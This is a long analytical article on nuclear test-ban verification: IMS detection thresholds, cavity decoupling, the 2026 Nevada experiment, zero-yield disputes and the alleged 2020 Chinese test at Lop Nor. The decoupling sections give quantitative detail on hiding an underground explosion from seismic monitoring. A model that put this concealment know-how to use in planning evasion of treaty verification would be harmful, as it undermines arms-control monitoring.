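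Suppose only four stations are close enough to detect an event, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If their detections are independent, the chance that at least three detect it is 95 per cent. With one station offline, that chance drops to 73 per cent. The actual detection threshold therefore changes from day to day with noise and outages.

An explosion below the threshold might still be detected, and a state planning a secret test would want the chance of that to be small. In the 2012 report, the National Academies, which are US scientific advisory bodies, put the 90 per cent detection threshold for ordinary underground explosions well below 1 kiloton worldwide. They estimate that even a tester who muffled the explosion as much as possible would have to stay below 1 kiloton in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America to reduce the chance of detection to 10 per cent.

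The detection threshold varies a lot between regions. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events in the IDC's bulletin for a large area around Lop Nor from 2003 to 2025. The number of earthquakes should rise steadily as magnitude decreases, but below about mb 4.0 the count is increasingly lower than expected, so the bulletin is missing real events. Under the Semipalatinsk relation, mb 4.0 corresponds to an explosion of about 250 tons. Sensitivity is much better in some other places. The National Research Council reports that the IMS can detect a 15-ton explosion at Novaya Zemlya. It also cites detections of chemical explosions of one or two tons in north-eastern China from about 300 km away.

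### Two reviews by the National Academies

In 1999 the US Senate refused to approve ratification of the treaty, partly because of concern about small or concealed tests, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), a summary of the 2012 report. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) examined how a state might cheat and pointed out that the state would have to suppress every kind of signal, including seismic waves, radioactivity and anything satellites can see.

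The 2002 committee concluded that a state could not confidently hide an explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons if the IMS was fully working. The two methods it thought might work were setting off the device in a large cavity and hiding its signal among mining blasts. By 2012, the National Research Council had found no new technique that would make either method easier. Monitoring had improved, mainly because seismologists had many more sensitive stations across Russia, China, Central Asia and the Middle East.

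Since then, the CTBTO has certified more stations and improved its software, and it now publicly claims Floyd's 500-ton figure. But that figure is for an explosion in close contact with the rock. Kitov wrote in 2026 that the IMS threshold is too high to catch a weapon-sized explosion in a suitable cavity, although he thinks template matching could lower the threshold considerably.

### Why a cavity weakens the signal

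In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close to the rock. The shock melts and crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it outward permanently, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy heats and compresses gas instead. If the cavity is large enough, the walls stay elastic, giving slightly under the pressure and then springing back, and the seismic waves are much weaker. This weakening is called decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times weaker the waves become.

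A 1-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity 25 metres in radius and a kilometre down would produce gas at up to about 100 times atmospheric pressure, according to the National Research Council. The salt and the weight of the rock above can contain that. Once a cavity is large enough for its walls to stay elastic, enlarging it doesn't weaken the seismic signal any further, so the decoupling factor has a maximum, usually cited as about 70.

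That figure comes from one explosion, the 1966 Sterling test, in which the United States set off a 380-ton nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome, inside a cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton test. The seismic waves were about 72 times weaker than those of an ordinary explosion of the same yield. Scientists had predicted they would be about 125 times weaker.

| Explosion | Yield | Cavity | Decoupling factor |
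|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, United States, 1966 | 0.38 kilotons | Salt, about 17 m in radius | about 72 |
| Azgir, Soviet Union, 1976 | 8–10 kilotons | Salt, about 37 m in radius | 12–15 |
| Mill Yard, United States, 1985 | Small | Soft rock, half-sphere 11 m in radius | Uncertain |
| Soviet chemical explosions | Not nuclear | Long, tunnel-like spaces | about 5–10 |

The Azgir cavity, in what is now Kazakhstan, was large but had only about half as much volume per kiloton as Sterling's. Its walls did not stay elastic, and the decoupling factor fell to between 12 and 15. Computer models later adjusted to match Sterling give a factor of 50 to 65 for the same explosion. A state that relied on those models could produce a signal about four times as strong as it expected.

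Accounts differ on whether other countries detected the Azgir explosion. Kitov says the cavity hid it from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. The National Research Council says many stations in Europe and Asia recorded it clearly, as did some as far away as Canada. It also cites news reports from the time that identified the explosion as a decoupled nuclear test. The Council's account is more convincing because it gives a magnitude, 4.06, and measurements from stations up to 2,760 km away.

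Experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons, but they disagree about whether it is practical between 1 and 10 kilotons. The National Research Council rejects the conclusion, sometimes drawn from Sterling, that a 70-kiloton test could be made to look like a 1-kiloton one. It says that nobody could fully decouple 70 kilotons, and that the IMS would confidently detect the 1-kiloton signal anyway.

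### What decoupling does to a 1-kiloton test

Under the Semipalatinsk relation, a 1-kiloton explosion in hard rock has an mb of 4.45. Policy studies usually treat a decoupling factor of 70 as if it divided the yield by 70, which leaves the signal of an ordinary explosion of about 14 tons:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(1/70) ≈ 3.1

With the factors of 5 to 10 measured in tunnel-like spaces, the same test would have an mb of 3.7 to 3.9.

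The magnitude for full decoupling may be too high. The decoupling factor of 70 applies to the strength of the waves, and magnitude is a logarithm of that strength, so the magnitude should fall by 1.85 rather than 1.4, which would give mb 2.6. The 1.4 figure is smaller because wave strength grows more slowly than yield in the Semipalatinsk relation. For salt at Azgir, the National Research Council estimates mb 2.4 for a fully decoupled 1-kiloton test and 3.4 for a 10-kiloton one.

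A fully decoupled 1-kiloton test would fall below mb 3.5, where the IDC's automatic screening starts. The IMS might still detect it in a well-covered region, but governments would probably need closer stations to identify it.

Those closer stations have an advantage because decoupling is less effective at high frequencies. An ordinary explosion crushes a wide zone of rock, and such a large source emits relatively little high-frequency energy. The source of a decoupled explosion is not much larger than the cavity, so a greater share of its energy is at high frequencies. For a 1-kiloton explosion, the National Research Council calculates that the decoupling factor drops from 70 to 30 at about 15 Hz and to 10 at about 25 Hz. Stations within regional distance often record frequencies up to 20 Hz in most of Russia, around the Chinese and Indian test sites, and throughout North Korea. The Earth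 absorbs nearly all of these high frequencies before they reach stations at intercontinental distances.

### What could expose a decoupled test

Digging a cavity produces a lot of rock. A cavity with a radius of 25 metres has a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres, roughly the same as seven kilometres of tunnel three metres wide and high. The National Research Council estimates that hiding a 1-kiloton explosion in the soft rock of the Nevada site would require a radius of about 40 metres, and so more than four times the volume. A satellite could photograph the heap of excavated rock, although a state could claim it was waste from a mine.

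A cavity is easier to make in salt, because engineers can dissolve the salt with water and pump out the brine. William Leith and Lawrence Turnbull, two American experts cited in the 2012 report, argued that a state could use such cavities for tests well above 1 kiloton. Industry has created very large ones to store oil and gas, so a new one would not necessarily look suspicious. But the state would also have to dispose of the brine. Dissolving a cubic metre of salt takes about six cubic metres of water, so the 25-metre cavity would require nearly 400,000 cubic metres.

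Geology also limits who could do this. Leith found widespread salt in China and Iran but none in North Korea, and there are no thick salt deposits at Lop Nor or Novaya Zemlya. Old nuclear explosions left eight salt cavities large enough to fully decouple an explosion of at least 1 kiloton, all in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Any seismic event near these cavities would attract attention immediately, because the areas have very few earthquakes.

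Radioactive gas might also escape. If the cavity walls stay elastic, there is little rebound to form a containment cage, and the gas stays under high pressure. Kitov expects some gas to escape through cracks in hard rock, so a test hidden from seismometers could still be easy to detect. He makes an exception for thick salt, which has few open cracks. His warning about hard rock is plausible but hard to quantify, and North Korea's 2009 test shows that a site in hard rock can hold its gas very well.

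A state testing its first device would also not know the yield in advance. If the designers dug a cavity for 1 kiloton and the device released 3, the pressure would be about three times as high as planned and the decoupling factor would drop sharply. They could allow for this by digging a much larger cavity, but they would then have more rock or brine to hide. Russia and China could predict their yields far better.

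The 2012 report's seismologists concluded that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 were not credible for the countries that most concerned the United States, and that monitors would probably detect them. Their conclusion seems right for a series of tests in that range, but is less certain for a single test near 1 kiloton by an experienced state with suitable salt deposits. It does not apply to explosions of a few hundred tons, which can be decoupled in a much smaller cavity.

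### Hiding among mine blasts and earthquakes

A state could instead set off its device during a large mining blast and hope that analysts would mistake the combined signal for that of an ordinary blast. But mining blasts produce much weaker signals than single charges of the same size, so a 1-kiloton nuclear test would stand out unless the state also decoupled it. To do that, the state would have to build a large cavity beside a busy mine. The 2012 committee added that seismologists now monitor mining regions more closely.

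Hiding a test behind an earthquake is harder still, because nobody can predict when one will occur. The crew would have to keep a device ready for months or years and fire it within minutes of a large earthquake, without knowing at which stations the earthquake's waves would mask those from the explosion. The committee did not include this among the methods that deserved serious discussion.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

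On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its former test site in Nevada to study decoupling. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme, said the data would improve its models and detection software. It presented the experiment partly as a response to the test it accuses China of conducting in 2020.

Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, describe the series to which the explosion appears to belong. Of its seven experiments, three are chemical explosions in the same tunnel, each with about 13.6 tonnes of the same explosive. The others study electromagnetic signals and the movement of gas and smoke in the air. Each charge is equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring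 of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). Only the space around the explosive changes from one shot to the next:

| Shot | Space around the explosive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A, coupled | Filled with sand | 18 October 2023 |
| B, fully decoupled | Half-sphere 11 m in radius | Planned for 2026 |
| DL, partly decoupled | Half-sphere 3.8 m in radius | Planned for 2027 |

NNSA did not say which shot it had fired. Shot B best fits the date and the description given by Matthew Napoli, a senior NNSA official. He described a very large cavity about 300 metres underground, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

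Because the yield, the rock and many of the instruments stay the same between shots, researchers can find the decoupling factor at each frequency by dividing the recordings of shot A by those of shot B. They can also compare the results with old nuclear tests in the same volcanic rock. When the explosive goes off, canisters inside it release tracer gases, including radioactive xenon. Sensors in boreholes and in the tunnel then measure how the gases move through the rock, which each shot damages to a different degree.

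So far the published results on the explosions come from shot A. Seismometers recorded it at distances of at least 300 km. This is encouraging for regional monitoring, because the signal should be roughly as strong as that of a fully decoupled 1-kiloton test if decoupling divides the yield by 70. Junor (2025) reports in *signatures of underground chemical explosions* that the first electromagnetic pulse was not oriented as a simple model predicted. Arena (2025) says in *Explosive evidence* that researchers are also revising their ideas about how carbon monoxide travels through the rock. NNSA's announcement of the September 2026 shot contained no measurements, and Napoli said only that the shot had produced a great deal of data.

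Researchers will learn more from the experiment about how decoupling works in volcanic rock than about how easily a state could hide a real weapon test. To give a 1-kiloton explosion as much room per ton as shot B, engineers would have to dig a chamber of about 170,000 cubic metres, more than 60 times as large as shot B's. Chemical explosives also produce many tonnes of gas, which a nuclear device does not.

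### What could a state learn from a test it could hide?

A laboratory can use an explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT to check that a weapon would not produce a significant nuclear yield in an accident. Distant sensors would be unlikely to identify a test that small. A state could use a test of tens or hundreds of tons, below the CTBTO's 500-ton figure, to try out a small fission weapon or study part of how a larger one works. A full test of the fission stage of a hydrogen bomb generally takes several kilotons. Hiding one would require decoupling on a scale that nobody has demonstrated, and no cavity could hide a full-scale test of the whole bomb.

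The 2002 committee thought Russia and China would be best able to hide a small test and learn from it, because they had so much earlier data to compare it with. But it thought the results would add little to the threat these countries already posed. States with less experience would be much less likely to keep a significant test secret. Small tests might help them lay the groundwork for a weapons programme, but would not let them master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing.

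American opponents of ratification consider small tests more valuable. They argue that Russia or China could use them to gain confidence in new or modified warheads, while the United States observed a stricter ban and learned nothing comparable. The 2012 report gives this argument some support, since it says that under a test ban states can confidently deploy only designs close to ones they have already tested. If an explosion of a few hundred tons let designers depart a little further from tested designs, it would have military value.

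Russia and China have modernised their arsenals since the 1990s without any test that the network identified. The 2012 committee took this as evidence that experienced states can maintain and modify their weapons without nuclear explosions, but a critic can reply that secret small tests may have helped. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing which designs changed and how much the designers trusted their calculations, and both are secret.

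The committees' case is strongest for newcomers, which have the most to learn from testing but are the least able to hide it. It is weaker for China, whose arsenal has grown substantially since the 2002 judgment that small tests would add little to the threat. But the 2012 committee also asked what states could gain from resuming full-scale tests if the ban collapsed. China has conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China would probably learn much more from open testing than from any explosion small enough to hide.

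## Why do states still dispute very small tests?

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size but does not define the term. Some fission occurs in experiments that the nuclear powers consider legal, so governments need a line between an experiment and a test. The line they chose depends on what happens inside a device within about a millionth of a second, which no distant sensor can measure.

### What zero yield means

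Early in the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to exempt small tests. Their proposed limits ranged from a few kilograms of TNT to a hundred tons or more. In August 1995 Bill Clinton committed the United States to a ban with no exemption, known as the zero-yield standard, and the other four established nuclear powers came to accept it. According to the Arms Control Association, all the negotiating parties understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction.

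Rodgers and Bermudez are more sceptical in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. They point out that the treaty contains no agreed definition, and they call zero yield more of a political distinction than a technical one. Governments share an understanding that they never wrote into the treaty.

The physical distinction depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. One fission leads to an average of kⁿ fissions in the nth generation. If k is below 1, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. At k = 0.9, for example, one fission leads to about ten in all. If k is above 1, the reaction is supercritical and grows for as long as k stays above 1. At k = 2, the reaction takes about 57 generations to release as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, and only 20 more to reach a kiloton.

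In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to squeeze a small amount of plutonium while keeping k below 1. The United States has carried out 34 of these since its testing moratorium began in 1992, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from SWP, a German foreign policy institute. The fission in such an experiment releases about as much energy as 0.1 milligrams of TNT, so even "zero yield" allows a tiny release. In 2009, only the United States and Russia admitted to subcritical experiments, but China probably conducted them too, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009).

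In a hydronuclear experiment, k rises slightly above 1 for a moment, and the fission usually releases much less energy than the chemical explosives do. American scientists at Los Alamos conducted several dozen such experiments during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, mainly to check that weapons would be safe in an accident. The zero-yield standard forbids such experiments. The Arms Control Association, drawing on the National Academies' 2012 report, says a test just above the threshold could also help check computer codes and some simple fission designs.

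Suppose scientists set off 20 kg of chemical explosive around a piece of plutonium. If the reaction stays subcritical, fission adds almost no energy. If it becomes slightly supercritical and releases the energy of 1 kg of TNT, the total energy rises by 5 per cent and the seismic magnitude by less than 0.02. The magnitude would be about 1 in both cases by the Semipalatinsk relation, far too small for a station hundreds of kilometres away to detect.

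Air sampling would not help either. Fission equivalent to 1 kg of TNT produces about 10¹⁰ becquerels of xenon-133, roughly what an average power reactor releases in ten days, and a sealed steel vessel can hold almost all of it. A burst of neutrons would distinguish the two kinds of experiment, but a few metres of rock absorb it. Satellites can photograph the tunnel entrance, but preparations for both kinds look much alike. A government that accuses another of hydronuclear testing therefore has to rely on other intelligence, such as intercepted messages or informants.

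### Novaya Zemlya, 1997 and 2019

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of roughly magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. American satellites had photographed activity at the test site there, and some US officials suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists then combined recordings from several countries and placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the site. A smaller event had followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. By November, an expert panel convened by the CIA had concluded that the first event was not nuclear, but the panel would not say for certain that it was an earthquake. Most seismologists now think it was an earthquake.

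The activity at the site was real but unrelated to the event. Russia has acknowledged carrying out subcritical experiments at Novaya Zemlya, which may explain what the satellites detected. Seismologists resolved the matter by locating the event, which they could do because several stations had recorded it.

In May 2019 the United States made a charge against Russia that nobody outside government could check in this way. Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not observing its testing moratorium to a zero-yield standard. When questioned, he said Russia was able to conduct such tests but did not cite a particular one. Two weeks later, his agency said more firmly that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. Russian officials denied the charge and called it a provocation.

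The State Department has repeated the accusation in its yearly compliance reports. In the 2020 edition, it called the Russian experiments inconsistent with the American zero-yield standard, which leaves open whether Russia interprets the ban in the same way. It also admitted that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019. The defence news site TWZ reports that the department accused Russia of supercritical testing again in the April 2025 edition. The United States has never published a date, location or yield for any of these tests, so the public has only the accusation and the denial to go on.

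American statements about China were more tentative at first. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably" carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. According to the Polish research institute PISM (2026), the department's 2020 report also said China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. TWZ found no mention of supercritical tests by China in the 2025 edition.

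### The charge of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test that produced a yield on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its tests. He also mentioned preparations for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", but gave no yield for the 2020 test. His remarks are in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

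Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event occurred at 09:18 UTC and had a magnitude of 2.75. PS23, an IMS seismic array at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, recorded the event. Yeaw put the source about 720 km away, at the Lop Nor test site, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and that the data did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast.

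On 23 February he was slightly more cautious, calling the event "a probable explosion" in a speech reported by Newsday. He based this assessment on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. He would not tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

According to Jewish World Review, Yeaw also said it was "impossible" to tell the size of the explosion from this data, but "pretty obvious" that it was at least supercritical. The seismic recording cannot show that it was supercritical, because seismic waves carry no information about k and a conventional explosive can produce a signal of this size. If Yeaw has good grounds for the claim, they must come from secret intelligence.

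China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, relied on the CTBTO's first statement about the event, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### The CTBTO's two statements

On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd (2026) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the IMS had detected no event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) published another statement, in which Floyd reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. He said they were far below the 500-ton level and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

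In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary for a Japanese research institute, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why Floyd reported the events only after eleven days, and suggests that American officials may have contacted the CTBTO in the meantime. A simpler explanation is that DiNanno had given only a date, and Floyd's first statement was about reports of tests in the hundreds of tons. When Yeaw publicly gave an exact time, Floyd answered the same day with what the IMS had recorded at "the specific time of 9:18am UTC".

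The IDC's procedures also fit this explanation. The Reviewed Event Bulletin normally requires detections at three primary stations, so it leaves out events that only one array recorded. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) found only one event in the bulletin for the area around Lop Nor that day, with a magnitude of 3.87 at 10:38 UTC, more than an hour after the alleged test. The bulletin does not include the 09:18 events, but an analyst might find them by looking at that minute of the Makanchi recording.

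The two statements are therefore compatible if the earlier one means that the IMS found no sign of an ordinary test of 500 tons or more. But Floyd's wording was broader. If nobody can tell what caused the two events, a small or muffled nuclear explosion remains possible, so Ambassador Li was wrong to take Floyd's statement as full proof that the accusation was false. Floyd had made an even broader claim in October 2025, when he said the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2025). His later comments to Rudaw about much lower confidence below 500 tons describe the network better.

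### How far were the events from the test site?

Floyd gave the approximate locations of the two events as 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E. China carried out its underground tests at Lop Nor in shafts near 41.55°N, 88.75°E and in tunnels near 41.7°N, 88.35°E. At this latitude, a degree of latitude is about 111 km and a degree of longitude about 84 km. The distance from the first location to the shafts is therefore

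√((0.90 × 111)² + (0.47 × 84)²) ≈ 107 km

The second location is about 90 km from the shafts. The tunnels are farther from both, at 130 to 140 km. Osugi also puts the coordinates well over 100 km from the test site.

These distances count against Yeaw's claim that the explosion was at the test site, but they do not disprove it, because a single array gives only a rough location. The array shows the direction a wave came from, and analysts estimate the distance from the time between the arrivals of the P and S waves. From Makanchi, near 46.8°N, 82.3°E, the directions to the shafts and tunnels lie between those to the two published locations, so the direction fits the test site.

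The distance fits less well, because the published locations are about 870 km from Makanchi and the test site is about 750 km from it. To move the events to the test site, an analyst would have to shorten the gap between the P and S waves by roughly ten seconds. That is a large correction, but S waves from a weak event are hard to pick out, and an analyst can easily confuse different types of S wave.

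The two locations are also 59 km apart, mainly because their directions from Makanchi differ by about four degrees. An error of that size would not be surprising for such weak signals, so both events could have happened in the same place.

### What independent experts found

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at 09:18 UTC. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they often are in an explosion. But NORSAR said that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence".

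An earthquake sends out P and S waves unevenly, so a station may lie in a direction where the P waves are strong and the S waves weak, which makes the earthquake look like an explosion. Analysts can average out this effect if they have several stations in different directions. NORSAR's finding makes an explosion more likely than it would be for a random small event, but a single station cannot provide much stronger evidence than that.

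Yeaw's comparison with past explosions has another weakness, which is that those explosions were much larger. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996. Even the smallest of these produced waves about 140 times as strong as those of a magnitude 2.75 event. The balance of P and S waves depends on frequency, and small explosions emit relatively more of their energy at high frequencies, so the large tests are an imperfect guide to small ones. The 2022 earthquake near Lop Nor that Gibbons and colleagues studied was easier to identify because its waves were about 110 times as strong as those of the 2020 event.

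Kitov searched IMS data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals that matched those of 76 earlier events. The search covered an area of about 780 by 750 km and listed 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed the list, so some may be false. Two thirds of the events fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, and most were in places already known for frequent events, so Kitov thinks mining and other industry caused the majority.

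Kitov's paper does not list the times of individual events, so readers cannot tell whether the software found the one at 09:18. The method was also poorly suited to finding a test at Lop Nor because none of its templates was a known nuclear explosion there. The templates came from bulletins that begin several years after China's last declared test. The search is more useful as a measure of how common small events are. If the list is roughly right, about ten occur in this area every day, so a weak signal from the general direction of Lop Nor is unremarkable by itself.

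Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 with images from 25 June, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant changes, including at Tunnel 5, where other analysts have noted a lot of activity since 2020. This is only weak evidence against a test, because the images cover one part of a large site and a small explosion in an existing tunnel might leave no trace at the surface.

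They also searched earthquake databases and found no event at the site that day. The closest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away, at 18:38 local time. That is 10:38 UTC, so it is almost certainly the event Kitov found in the IDC's bulletin. It was too late and too far away to be the alleged test.

Stone's *Can it Be An Earthquake*, an excerpt from a news article in *Science*, reports that satellite images of more recent construction at Lop Nor show three new tunnels and tall drilling rigs. The imagery analyst Renny Babiarz thinks two recently dug shafts are "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield. If so, they would support the American claim about preparations more than the claim about 2020. But SWP points out that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

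### Two signals, one explosion?

Yeaw described a single explosion, but the IMS recorded two events. SWP, in the most detailed analysis since February, suggests that an explosion in a cavity caused the first signal and the cavity's collapse caused the second. It says the pattern matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts.

SWP goes further here than the evidence allows. According to Stone, closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion and a collapse, or from earthquakes. A collapse after 12 seconds would also be very fast. The cavity left by the Atrisco test in Nevada took about 20 minutes to collapse, and the collapse after North Korea's 2017 test came after eight and a half minutes. Decoupling works well only if the cavity walls spring back without breaking, so the roof is less likely to fall after a successful decoupled test. A collapse would be more plausible if the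 explosion was too large for its cavity or the rock was already weak. Both events would also need to have happened in the same place, which is possible but unproven because their locations are uncertain.

### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

If the event was an explosion, its size depends mostly on how much a cavity weakened the signal. For an explosion in close contact with the rock, the Semipalatinsk relation gives

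log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27

so Y is about 0.0054 kilotons, or a little over 5 tons. The table multiplies this by possible decoupling factors and repeats the calculation with the Nevada relation.

| Assumed setting | Decoupling factor | Yield, Semipalatinsk relation | Yield, Nevada relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close contact with the rock | 1 | 5 tons | 36 tons |
| Tunnel-like space | 5–10 | 27–54 tons | 180–360 tons |
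| Cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 110–220 tons | 720–1,400 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tons | 2,500 tons |

The Arms Control Association took its range of 20 to 40 for rock from the 2012 report. This range is more relevant to Lop Nor than the factor of 70, because China tested there in granite and other hard rocks. The 2012 report found no thick salt deposits at the test site, although Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that Lop Nor suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. A layer of salt on a dry lake bed would not be deep enough to hold a large cavity.

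Published estimates fall in the same broad range. According to Osugi, NORSAR calculated 3 to 15 tons. SWP reports a State Department estimate of 10 tons for an explosion in close contact with the rock, and multiplies this by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. Dando told NPR that the magnitude would correspond to perhaps tens of tons, but that a large cavity could hide hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

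None of these figures is reliable, because the formulas come from much larger explosions. The signal from a small explosion probably grows almost in proportion to its yield, so the slope would be closer to 1 than to 0.75. With a slope of 1, the Semipalatinsk relation gives 20 tons instead of 5. Yeaw also did not say which magnitude scale he used, and magnitudes measured at nearby stations can differ from mb by several tenths. An error of 0.3 would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5. If the decoupling factor of 70 applies to the strength of the waves instead of the yield, the upper estimate rises from 380 tons to about 1,600.

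SWP treats the figure of 200 to 400 tons as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, because a legal experiment with chemical explosives would be smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the figure is that high only if China hid the explosion in a cavity, which is part of what the analysis is meant to establish. Without a cavity, 5 or 10 tons of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the signal, less than the United States set off in its Nevada tunnel in October 2023. A mining blast of about a kiloton, fired in sequence, could also produce a signal this strong. Yeaw says the recording shows a single firing, but he has not published the analysis behind this.

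SWP calls the evidence inconclusive, although it thinks China's failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation strengthens the accusation. That is a weak argument, since China would have good reason to keep its test site secret whether or not it had carried out a nuclear test. The public data show that something small happened in the direction of Lop Nor, with some features of an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. Tong Zhao, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the charge seriously because secret intelligence may support it and the site has been so active for years. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but other governments cannot check the intelligence.

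Even if there was a nuclear yield, China may not have intended it. Rodgers and Bermudez point to Coulomb-C, an American safety test in December 1957 that unexpectedly released the energy of 500 tons of TNT. A Chinese safety experiment might have gone wrong similarly. But DiNanno accused China of several tests and of preparing larger ones, and an accident would explain only one of the alleged tests.

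### What is at stake

The United States has tied its own testing policy to these accusations. On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump announced that it would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said this would not involve nuclear explosions, but in February 2026 Yeaw said that China and Russia set the standard for an equal basis. If they are conducting small supercritical tests, as the US government claims, that standard would allow the United States to do the same. After Trump's announcement, Russia's defence minister, Andrey Belousov, proposed preparing for tests at Novaya Zemlya. According to SWP, the United States could conduct a basic test within six to ten months of a decision. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired the day before DiNanno made his charge. CTBTO's *The longest nuclear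 test-free period since 1945* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the current period without a declared or detected test passed the previous record of more than eight years. One acknowledged test, however small, would end that period and give other states a reason to test too.

### What would settle the dispute?

Recordings from more seismic stations would help a great deal. China has its own stations in Xinjiang, much closer to Lop Nor than Makanchi is, and could publish what they recorded at 09:18. Clear signals from several directions would fix the location, as they did in 1997, and show whether the S waves were weak everywhere or only towards Kazakhstan. A depth of 10 km or more would rule out a test. If the event was a shallow explosion at the test site, the American case would be much stronger, but somebody would still have to show that the explosion was nuclear. According to Yeaw,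 China has refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the ones the United States allows near its site in Nevada.

Inspectors could still find proof of fission underground. More than six years after the event, any radioactive xenon and argon-37 have decayed, but caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and would remain in the cavity. Inspectors would need to know the event's location accurately before they could drill for it. The smallest circle containing both published locations covers about 2,700 square kilometres, almost three times the area the treaty allows for an inspection. The treaty also does not provide for inspections until it enters into force.

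Osugi also mentions the treaty's provisions for consultation and for announcing large chemical explosions, which are not in effect either. Consultation might have helped in 2020, because a state can explain an event without opening its test site. Advance notice probably would not have helped, because it applies to explosions of 300 tons or more, and a single charge that large in hard rock would have a magnitude of about 4.1.

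Even a dense seismic network would not be enough for experiments close to zero yield. States would need to take measurements beside the device, such as neutron counts, and agree on how to do so without revealing its design. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured one nuclear test at the other country's site, which helped to settle the Cold War dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. They only had to measure the size of a large explosion, which reveals less about a weapon than the behaviour of its plutonium does. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four established nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

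Rodgers and Bermudez recommend that the five agree on a definition of a nuclear test and allow visits to each other's sites. If the United States insists on testing, they would accept an agreement that permits monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons. The IMS could check that limit much better than zero yield, at least for unmuffled explosions. But according to the 2012 report, tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs. The agreement would therefore legalise some of the weapons development that the treaty is supposed to prevent.

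## Who runs the network, who judges its findings, and why do states trust it?

In the dispute over June 2020, governments disagreed about what a recording from Kazakhstan meant but did not dispute that it was genuine. Rivals can agree that a recording is genuine because of how the treaty divides the work among host states, the staff in Vienna and the member governments.

### Who does what

Under Article IV of the treaty, each host state owns and operates the stations it is responsible for, while the CTBTO in Vienna has authority over the whole network (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). Its staff set the technical requirements, check equipment and train local operators. The CTBTO reports that they helped maintain or repair more than 130 stations in 2025.

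They depend on the host government even to get spare parts through customs. A facility agreement exempts this equipment from taxes and duties, but only 50 of the 89 host states have signed one, and only 42 of these agreements are in force.

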